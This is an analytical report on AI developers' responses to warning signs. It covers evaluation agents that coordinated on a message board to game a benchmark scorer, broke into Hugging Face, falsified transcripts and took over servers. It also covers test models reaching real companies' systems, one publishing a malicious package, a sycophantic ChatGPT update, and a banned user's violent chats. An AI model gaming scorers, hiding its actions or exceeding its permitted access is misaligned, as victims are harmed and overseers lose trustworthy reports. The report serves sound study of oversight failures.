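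The message board and its significance were still "not apparent" to the leaders handling the repair, even though responders had found the board on June 27. Poor contact between researchers and security staff may have been the problem in May, but by July the incident-response staff had apparently lost track of the information themselves, in only eight days. The June responders may have recorded it in a ticket that nobody reopened, or a different shift may have handled the outage.

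It is also unclear who allowed the evaluations to resume, and whether that person knew about the June alert. Someone who knew only that an attacker had exploited a flaw and that engineers had fixed it could reasonably have approved this, but anyone who also knew that the agents had been coordinating with one another should have asked what would stop them from doing it again.

### July 11 to 21: Hugging Face notices first

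Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later studied the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

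OpenAI mentions no alert in its account of those three days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. At that point, OpenAI's staff evidently saw the company as a possible victim.

On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for sensors belonging to the security tool.

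On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. They contacted Hugging Face again, but it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

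If Hugging Face already had the server's name on July 17, which is uncertain, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing evidence. But OpenAI's question was about its own data, and neither company had much reason to do so while both thought of OpenAI as a customer.

The port sweep, the outage and the account activity all happened on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says that even the activity behind the July 19 alert was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. So OpenAI discovered that its agents had harmed another company because they also happened to attack OpenAI. Otherwise, it might not have found out until Hugging Face traced the intrusion back to its server.

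The agents also tried to hide some of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which made it look as though the agents had run a different command. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The tampering probably did little to delay the discovery, since OpenAI's routine monitoring mostly covered other work. It would be a bigger problem for a company that relied on transcripts to catch this sort of behaviour.

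### The warning that did reach executives

Months before the breach, the two employees had warned top executives by email about poor monitoring during tests, and the executives had cited the release date in reply. According to the New York Times report in DT Next, staff had also asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and two employees said that the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, defended the company's handling of safety reports but acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not deny the email exchange.

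Unlike the other signs, these emails reached top executives directly, with no middle manager in between to summarise or block them. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. The newspaper did not name the executives who replied to the emails.

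The emails are good evidence that executives knew about a weakness in monitoring, but weaker evidence that anyone foresaw agents attacking another company. Employees at a fast-growing company can always find something that needs more security, and executives have to turn down some of their requests. The published account doesn't reveal how many similar emails the executives received, or whether the employees proposed a specific fix.

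Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Those warnings were about foreign governments and other outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets, not about agents getting out, but they may still have influenced how executives read the later emails. People who have heard about lax security for more than three years, without a disaster that they know of, may not see the next warning as new information.

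Outsiders also had trouble getting through to OpenAI. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a bug that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Their report sat in OpenAI's official bug programme until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who he said were all responsive. The people who could deal with the problem were willing to listen, but they had not learned of it through the formal channel.

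### Why the tests kept running

Of the possible explanations, a gap in monitoring has the most support, because OpenAI admits it. The company had automated systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI says they focused more on employees' use of models for coding than on research runs. After the breach, it tested one of the additional protections from its commercial products, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. In early experiments on a set of runs from the incident, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

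OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That sounds plausible, but the company expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so an ordinary monitor from early July might have done worse.

Better monitoring could have ended the silence between July 8 and July 19. Inadequate monitoring is a much weaker explanation for what happened on June 27 and July 7, when people already had evidence. On June 27, an extra alert would presumably have gone to the same on-call staff who had just reviewed a message board and a route into the network and advised carrying on.

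OpenAI explains the weak response by saying that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This explanation fits the record, though it is also comfortable for the company because it means that nobody in particular was at fault. Security staff saw a port sweep during a hacking test, and later a flaw in a supplier's software. Whoever ran ExploitGym may have had another sign in the results. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. An evaluation team would normally treat that as a problem with the test. It turned out that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

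Each of these descriptions was accurate, but none on its own indicated a danger to Hugging Face. Someone had to combine them to see the danger, and no one at OpenAI seems to have had that job. Together, they described agents that could not do their assigned tasks, were helping one another to cheat and had found ways onto the internet.

Still, the lack of a category can't explain everything. The team in May saw agents on the internet without permission, and they didn't need a new concept to recognise that as a broken rule. By July 5 the responders had a suitable category, because they had opened a security incident over an administrator-level compromise. Even so, the evaluations were running again two days later.

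Another possibility is that staff could let a test continue on their own authority and did not have to tell anyone more senior. OpenAI's account uses the word "advised" for June 27, which suggests that the on-call staff made a recommendation, and nothing in the account suggests that the question went to an executive. The company now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate and to clarify who can pause or end a test, so the earlier rules were probably unclear. On July 19 responders began stopping runs within hours, so someone evidently had the power to do that by then, but it is unclear whether the on-call staff had it in June.

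In principle, any employee could have triggered OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan by reporting what they saw, but the technical report contains no sign that anyone used the plan before July 19. OpenAI says it is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model pursuing something its developers did not intend), which suggests the plan lacked one.

Almost all the evidence about pressure from launch dates comes from the emails. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention a release schedule in connection with June 27 or July 7. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch depended on it directly. However, the tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Staff may have restarted the evaluations after two days because they were in a hurry, or because they believed they had fixed the problem.

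Pressure could have had its effect earlier, though. If executives turned down better monitoring in the spring to protect the schedule, that decision left the staff on duty in June and July with less information, even if nobody mentioned a deadline to them. Confirming this would require knowing whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have covered these runs.

The loss of information between June 27 and July 5 looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy than her normalisation of deviance, because nobody is known to have recognised the June behaviour as a repeat of May's and accepted it. But almost none of the staff's reasoning is public. OpenAI doesn't quote the on-call notes, the messages between teams or the discussion before the evaluations resumed. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents, and their remit didn't cover how OpenAI's staff responded. Forlini adds that OpenAI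 did not publish the agents' prompt, which would help establish how far they strayed from their instructions.

More information may become public. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. If those documents include the notes from June 27, they should show whether the on-call staff considered the danger and judged it small, or never considered that anyone outside OpenAI could be at risk.

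The June decision may look worse in hindsight than it was. The advice to continue was understandable if hacking tests had already set off hundreds of port-sweep alerts, all of them harmless, but OpenAI hasn't published how many there were. However, the unauthorised administrator accounts already existed when the alert came, so a closer look at the server might have exposed them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

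The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that someone had taken over a server its agents used, and its responders had seen those agents coordinating through that server ten days earlier. If OpenAI had paused for a few days to find out what the agents had been doing before starting more, it would probably have connected these two facts.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

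Models from three other developers also broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, and all three incidents came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure.

| Developer | When its models broke in | When it found out | How it found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | An alert about its own systems, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | July 21 |
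| Anthropic | From April | July 24 | A review of old tests, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| Google | May | Late July | A notice from its outside tester | September 18 |
| Meta | By late July | Probably late July | A notice from the same tester | August 5 |

OpenAI found out nine days after the break-in, compared with roughly two to three months at Google and about three months at Anthropic. Its speed had more to do with the size of the attack than with its vigilance. Hundreds of agents attacking a technology company for days are hard to overlook, and Hugging Face noticed them. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find out if the delay is counted from the first sign its staff saw.

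Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic could contact only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

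The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts since the spring. In the four runs against one company, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and continued anyway. In another run, it published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers share code. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package about an hour later, after it had run on 15 real systems. This outside defence caught part of the attack, but Anthropic did not learn of it until its own review.

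Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped, and that it and its testing partner could both have read the transcripts more thoroughly. But only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a person picking transcripts at random would have had to read about 15,400 to have an even chance of finding one. Realistically, only an automatic search could have caught the problem, and someone would have had to decide in advance to look for real-world access.

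Anthropic distinguishes its incidents from OpenAI's because its models did not break out of anything. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the testing machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli company that ran the evaluation environment. Claude mostly assumed the systems it found were part of the exercise. Its behaviour was therefore less alarming than that of OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic's failure to notice the incidents is no less serious for that.

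Irregular was also connected to incidents involving Google's and Meta's models. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using credentials it had found online, in a test whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in an outside service. Business Standard's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that Meta learned of this from Irregular, whose misconfiguration had left the model with internet access. It also reports that OpenAI had an incident in the same evaluation, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

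Four of the leading developers therefore relied on one tester's assurance that its environment was sealed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests involving the internet would run. A developer could assume that Irregular was controlling access, while Irregular could assume that the developer wanted the access or was monitoring the model. Information can be lost between companies as easily as between teams, and because these developers shared a supplier, the same gap opened at several of them at once.

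Google and Meta also found out from the supplier. According to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, Irregular reviewed its past tests after the Hugging Face breach became public, and Google says it learned of its own incidents through this review. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. One company's public statement had thus prompted searches at Anthropic and Irregular that, within about ten days, uncovered incidents no developer's internal monitoring had caught.

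Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Origo's *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026) reports that Google justified the delay by saying Gemini had done no damage and had stopped as soon as it recognised the mistake. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incidents too late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly.

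Google's reasons have some merit, since Gemini behaved better than OpenAI's agents or the Claude model that carried on. But they concern how bad the incident was, and even a harmless incident can be worth knowing about. If Google had found and published its May incidents that month, OpenAI would have had a public example of a model leaving its test environment weeks before its on-call staff had to judge the June alert. The other developers already knew by late July, so Google's silence after that probably did them little harm, but it left the public thinking that Google had avoided the problem.

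The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, also caught some incidents. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that the institute ran 122 cybersecurity evaluations on seven frontier models, and that agents took unauthorised action on the open internet in ten of the evaluations. There were 19 separate incidents, almost all involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, which in some cases invented online identities and tried to persuade the real maintainers of software projects to accept malicious code. Unauthorised action occurred in about one evaluation in twelve, so any tester with access to the internet traffic should expect to see it.

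OpenAI saw a sign on June 27 and decided to carry on, whereas in the accounts from Anthropic, Google and Meta, the failure came at the first step, because no one was looking. That difference may be real, or it may reflect how much each company has published. OpenAI released 37 pages, including a detailed timeline, under heavy public pressure. Meta promised a full retrospective, and Google has made only short statements. Anthropic's first account also gave an incomplete picture of what its models had been doing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in October that Claude had also submitted real web forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use.

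## Which signals count? User metrics, tester doubts and flagged conversations

Anthropic and Google missed their models' break-ins because nobody was looking at the evidence. A company with hundreds of millions of users, however, often collects far more ratings, complaints and flagged conversations than its staff can investigate, so it has to decide which signals are strong enough to justify holding back an update or calling the police. OpenAI has had to explain two of these decisions in public. In April 2025 it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, although some of its testers had felt that something was wrong. Two months later it banned a user for violent conversations without telling the police, and in February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

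### An update that users liked

A sycophantic model gives answers meant to win people's approval instead of better answers, typically through the flattery and easy agreement that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

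OpenAI traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

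Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the finished update:

| Evidence | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which run set tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations, which can block a launch | No failure reported | They mostly dealt with malicious users |
| An A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it | People often like flattery |
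| Hands-on testing by experienced model designers | Some felt the model was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy |

OpenAI employees had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had led to a test that an update had to pass before launch.

OpenAI says it considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because the users who had tried it responded well. In its two accounts, the company doesn't name the person who decided or mention a target for usage, although the A/B test measured usage. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

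The A/B result shouldn't have reassured anyone about this fault, because people tend to enjoy flattery in the moment. In an invented example, one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. If 90% of the faulty updates do well with users, compared with 70% of the sound ones, a good A/B result raises the chance further, to about 36%. An executive reassured by the good result is moving the estimate in the wrong direction, and running the test on ten times as many users would only make the executive more confident.

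Still, there was a reasonable case for launching. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and people who know a model well often notice harmless changes in tone. If every such impression stopped a launch, executives would soon learn to ignore the testers. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while staff asked the testers for examples of answers that felt wrong and checked whether the new version endorsed bad ideas more often than the old one.

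The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This fast correction supports the developers' argument for learning from release, but it depended on users recognising the flattery and objecting to it. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 200 million of them used the new version and it pushed one in 100,000 into a harmful decision, 2,000 people would be affected. Many would have no reason to blame ChatGPT, and some might have given the conversation a thumbs-up.

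### When a doubt is enough

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed how it approves launches. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. Staff could block one based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations even for minor updates.

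The commitment to act on impressions addresses the mistake directly, but it doesn't specify how strong an impression has to be or who judges that. In its shorter account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people get tired of, but it would help less when a model keeps someone contented for months while encouraging a delusion.

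Doubts can stop even an important release, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' security concerns. But security was already an accepted reason for delay, and the researchers could point to the Hugging Face breach two months earlier. The testers in April 2025 had only a feeling about the model's manner, and the metrics were good. A harder test of the new rule would be for OpenAI to stop a launch because testers disliked how a model behaved, even though users loved it.

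### The banned account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others questioned whether the case met the standard for involving the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

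OpenAI's standard for telling the police about a user was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, and OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning. Requiring imminence works badly for deciding whether to tell the police about someone at all, though it is sensible for deciding whether to send officers to their door that night. The attack came about eight months later, so in June even a reviewer who knew the date could have concluded that it wasn't imminent.

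The safety evaluations for the April update had a similar weakness. OpenAI had designed them mainly to stop malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting harm to well-meaning ones. A warning can easily fall below a threshold set for a different problem, and staff may then take this as evidence that the danger is small.

The ban enforced OpenAI's rules but did little to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this user's second account only after the attacker's name became public. The magazine Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had praised a homemade ammunition device in the months before the attack and advised on improving it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). If those conversations took place on the second account, OpenAI's monitoring probably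 missed more specific evidence than its reviewers had seen in June.

The police had information that OpenAI lacked. Officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, and the authorities had once temporarily removed firearms from it. Someone who knew about both the removed guns and the conversations would have had more reason to worry than someone who knew about only one. A referral might still not have prevented the attack, since the police already knew of some risk.

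Outsiders may soon be able to judge how alarming the messages were. On December 3, 2026, a US judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law to argue for secrecy, but British Columbia opposed sealing the logs and the police had not requested it. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. Secrecy would protect OpenAI's reputation as well as users' privacy, so it is hard to tell from these disputes how much the company values privacy for its own sake.

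### Who could call the police

Accounts differ on who decided in June 2025 not to alert the authorities. Fortune (2026) reported that the dozen employees made the decision after debating it. Financial Express attributes it to the company's leadership, although both articles draw on the Wall Street Journal.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints from people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint also alleges, "on information and belief", that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. This legal phrase means that the plaintiff thinks the claim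 is true but may not yet be able to prove it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon also denied that political or public relations considerations played any part, and said the investigators and the legal department report to him. He does not name who made the decision in the remarks Bond quotes. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, has since told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

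If Kwon and Fishman are right, the investigators could argue for calling the police but could not make the decision, and Kwon would presumably settle any disagreement between them and the lawyers. That arrangement could favour caution about privacy and legal risk even if nobody was thinking about publicity. Their account would also mean that the warning reached the decision-makers, as the testers' doubts had in April, and that these people, who had other responsibilities, found it too weak.

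The two groups also disagreed about referrals more generally. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and decide on criteria for referrals. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigators wanted to refer far more, while the lawyers argued for giving users more privacy, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed internally.

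OpenAI told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting classmates and teachers in sessions that lasted hours. The Texas teenager had uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun, and ChatGPT had taken part in the role-play. When the Journal published its report, employees knew of no violence he had committed.

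On the published evidence, the Texas case looks at least as alarming as the Tumbler Ridge one. Staff reading both sets of conversations might well have picked the wrong user as the likely killer, so the comparison is a useful check on hindsight. It also raises doubts about the threshold, because the Texas teenager had apparently specified a place, a weapon and intended victims, and only a date seems to have been missing.

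### The case for a high threshold

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and many who write about violence are working on a story or venting anger they will never act on. OpenAI argued that reporting too many of them could do harm, particularly when police arrive unannounced and frighten a young person and their family. Futurism reported readers' objections that armed officers often lack the training to calm a mental health crisis. It also warned of swatting, in which someone makes violent threats while posing as another person so that police will raid that person's home.

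A lower threshold also means more false alarms, and each one can lead to police visiting a harmless person's home. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content each year, and ten of the users are planning an attack.

| Threshold | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: refers 0.2% of harmless users | 3 of 10 | about 20 | 1 in 8 |
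| Low: refers 2% of harmless users | 7 of 10 | about 200 | 1 in 30 |

With the lower threshold, four more attackers are found, but police also visit 180 more harmless people, or 45 for each extra attacker. If only half the referrals of attackers prevent an attack, police visit 90 more harmless people for each extra attack prevented. Many people would accept this to prevent a school shooting if the visits were gentle conversations. They might feel differently if officers shot someone in distress during a few of the visits.

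A low threshold could also become less effective over time, because users who expect the company to call the police may stop confiding in ChatGPT or switch to another model. If they downloaded a model, no developer would see their conversations with it. Adam Hadley, who runs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, told the British inquiry that people can download some models, remove their safety limits and question them as often as they like.

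The incentive view is less useful here than it is for launches. A company that needlessly delays a launch suffers much of the harm itself, but wrongly reporting a user mostly harms the user and the police. A company that cares only about itself could therefore report too many users or too few, depending on which mistake it expects to cause it more trouble. Before February 2026, OpenAI may have worried more about angering its users. Since then, it has faced dozens of lawsuits over failing to report users.

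There are options besides a ban and a police referral, and OpenAI has since introduced some. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes parental controls, added in autumn 2025, which can alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress, and a planned feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. These are mainly for users who may be in danger themselves, and they work only if someone has set them up. The company could also keep watching for a banned user's return, which would not require telling anyone.

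### New criteria and old flags

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team two weeks after the shooting. They warned that the government would legislate if the company did not quickly improve its safety protocols, Reuters reported in *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). On February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to AI minister Evan Solomon to explain what the company was changing.

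Under the newer criteria, OpenAI can refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds that automated systems use to flag violence. OpenAI said in April that staff use structured criteria to assess the most serious cases in depth.

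OpenAI's referrals seem to have risen sharply. HeadTopics reports that the company made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 for credible and imminent attack planning, which is at least 25 times the earlier pace. The figure deserves some caution, because the article gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge shooting wrong. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports a complaint by Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, that OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps. If the referral figure is roughly right, it counts against her complaint, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has become better at recognising danger. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many of the people OpenAI referred the police considered a real threat, and how many attackers OpenAI still missed.

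Other developers have probably faced similar decisions, since the British inquiry reviewed a list of more than 30 cases involving eleven AI models. Much more is known about OpenAI's choices, largely because of leaks and lawsuits.

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so apparently before the shooting. It isn't clear when the looser criteria took effect. If they took effect before February 10, staff who checked old bans against them could have noticed the account again in time to warn the police.

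Banning a user ends the company's handling of the case but gives little indication of what that person will do next. In March, Solomon asked Altman to have OpenAI review every message it had flagged over the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Anthropic later found its models' break-ins through a similar search of old records.

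## Do funders and compute suppliers change what a developer acts on?

When Evan Solomon wanted OpenAI to reread a year of flagged messages, he could ask Altman and hint at new laws. Companies that supply a developer's money and computing power can get its attention more quickly, by declining to invest again or by renting the machines to someone else.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations respond most to the outsiders they can't do without, which they called resource dependence. A supplier has more influence when its resource is more vital, when there are fewer other sources, and when it has more discretion over who gets the resource and how they use it. A bakery needs electricity every day, but the power company can't tell the bakery what to bake, because the company has to serve everyone on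 published terms.

Frontier developers need compute to train models and answer customers, and it has few sources. Only a handful of companies design suitable chips, and most of them rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A supplier's freedom to withdraw depends mostly on its contract. A cloud company that has signed for ten years has given up much of that freedom. SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes the rival model Grok, has kept more of it in supplying Anthropic. Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's filing from May, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal. The exit clause helps Anthropic if it wants to scale back, but it also lets a competitor take the machines away.

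Money is easier to replace than compute, and shareholders can't demand their money back from the company. Investors have the most influence over a developer that will soon need more money. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, cited reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $135 million a day.

People who worry about developers' dependence on funders and compute suppliers often conflate three claims. The first is that funders get developers to suppress warnings. The second is that warnings reach decision-makers, but dependence gives developers more to lose by acting on them. The third is that dependence may affect what staff look for, so that some warnings are never produced.

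### Investors, suppliers, customers and rivals

Anthropic had to describe its ties to funders and compute suppliers in detail when it sold shares to the public. OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially in June 2026, so its ties are known mainly from announcements. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27% in late 2025, after an investment of $13.75 billion. The table lists the other main ties. Those for OpenAI are as the companies announced them in 2025 and early 2026. Most of the figures for Anthropic come from two Hindustan Times accounts of its filing, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* and *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

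| Company | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% stake; $250 billion cloud contract; sells OpenAI's models | Investor; $44.9 billion cloud contract; sells Claude |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion of investment; $38 billion cloud contract, later enlarged | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more; $110 billion cloud contract; sells Claude |
| Google | Rents it some compute; competes with it | About $23 billion invested, up to $20 billion more; $121 billion in commitments; sells Claude; competes with it |
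| Nvidia | $30 billion of investment; supplies chips | Investor; supplies chips, partly through cloud companies |
| Oracle | Over $300 billion of computing capacity across five years | No major tie disclosed |
| SoftBank | $30 billion of investment in 2026, after leading a $40 billion round in 2025 | No major tie disclosed |
| Broadcom | Designs chips with it | Investor; $161 billion in equipment leases |
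| SpaceXAI | Competes with it | Up to $120.5 billion of compute; competes with it |

Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft in its filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales through their clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns that the three companies can see its pricing and could favour their own models, and that moving its work to other providers would be expensive and slow. Google could therefore hurt Anthropic as a supplier, distributor or competitor, and Anthropic's executives know this even if nobody at Google mentions it.

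Financing and compute sometimes come through the same deal. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes an Amazon credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute on schedule. It also describes about $35 billion of debt on Google chips that Anthropic leases, $29 billion of which Broadcom has guaranteed. Replacing one of these partners would mean replacing both a lender and a supplier.

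The suppliers also have money at risk. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price the company set for its shares in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. Such a supplier has reason to prevent a scandal, but also to keep its customer growing.

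Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of the two pauses and some of its customers move to the other, these investors lose less than the developer does. They would lose more from an accident that turned the public against the whole industry. So in principle they should be more relaxed about a pause than shareholders who have invested in only one of the two. There is little public sign that they have pressed for one.

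Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams depend on a parent company rather than outside funders. At the start of 2026, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115–135 billion. Advertising pays for much of this, so both companies can still pay their bills if a model is delayed. Google also designs its own AI chips, though it still needs manufacturers to make them.

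A parent company is the most concentrated source of funding and compute. A research team at Google DeepMind that can't get machines from Google has nowhere else to ask. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI, and that Google had refused. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. A safety warning there would upset fewer outside funders, but fewer outsiders could insist that Zuckerberg take it seriously.

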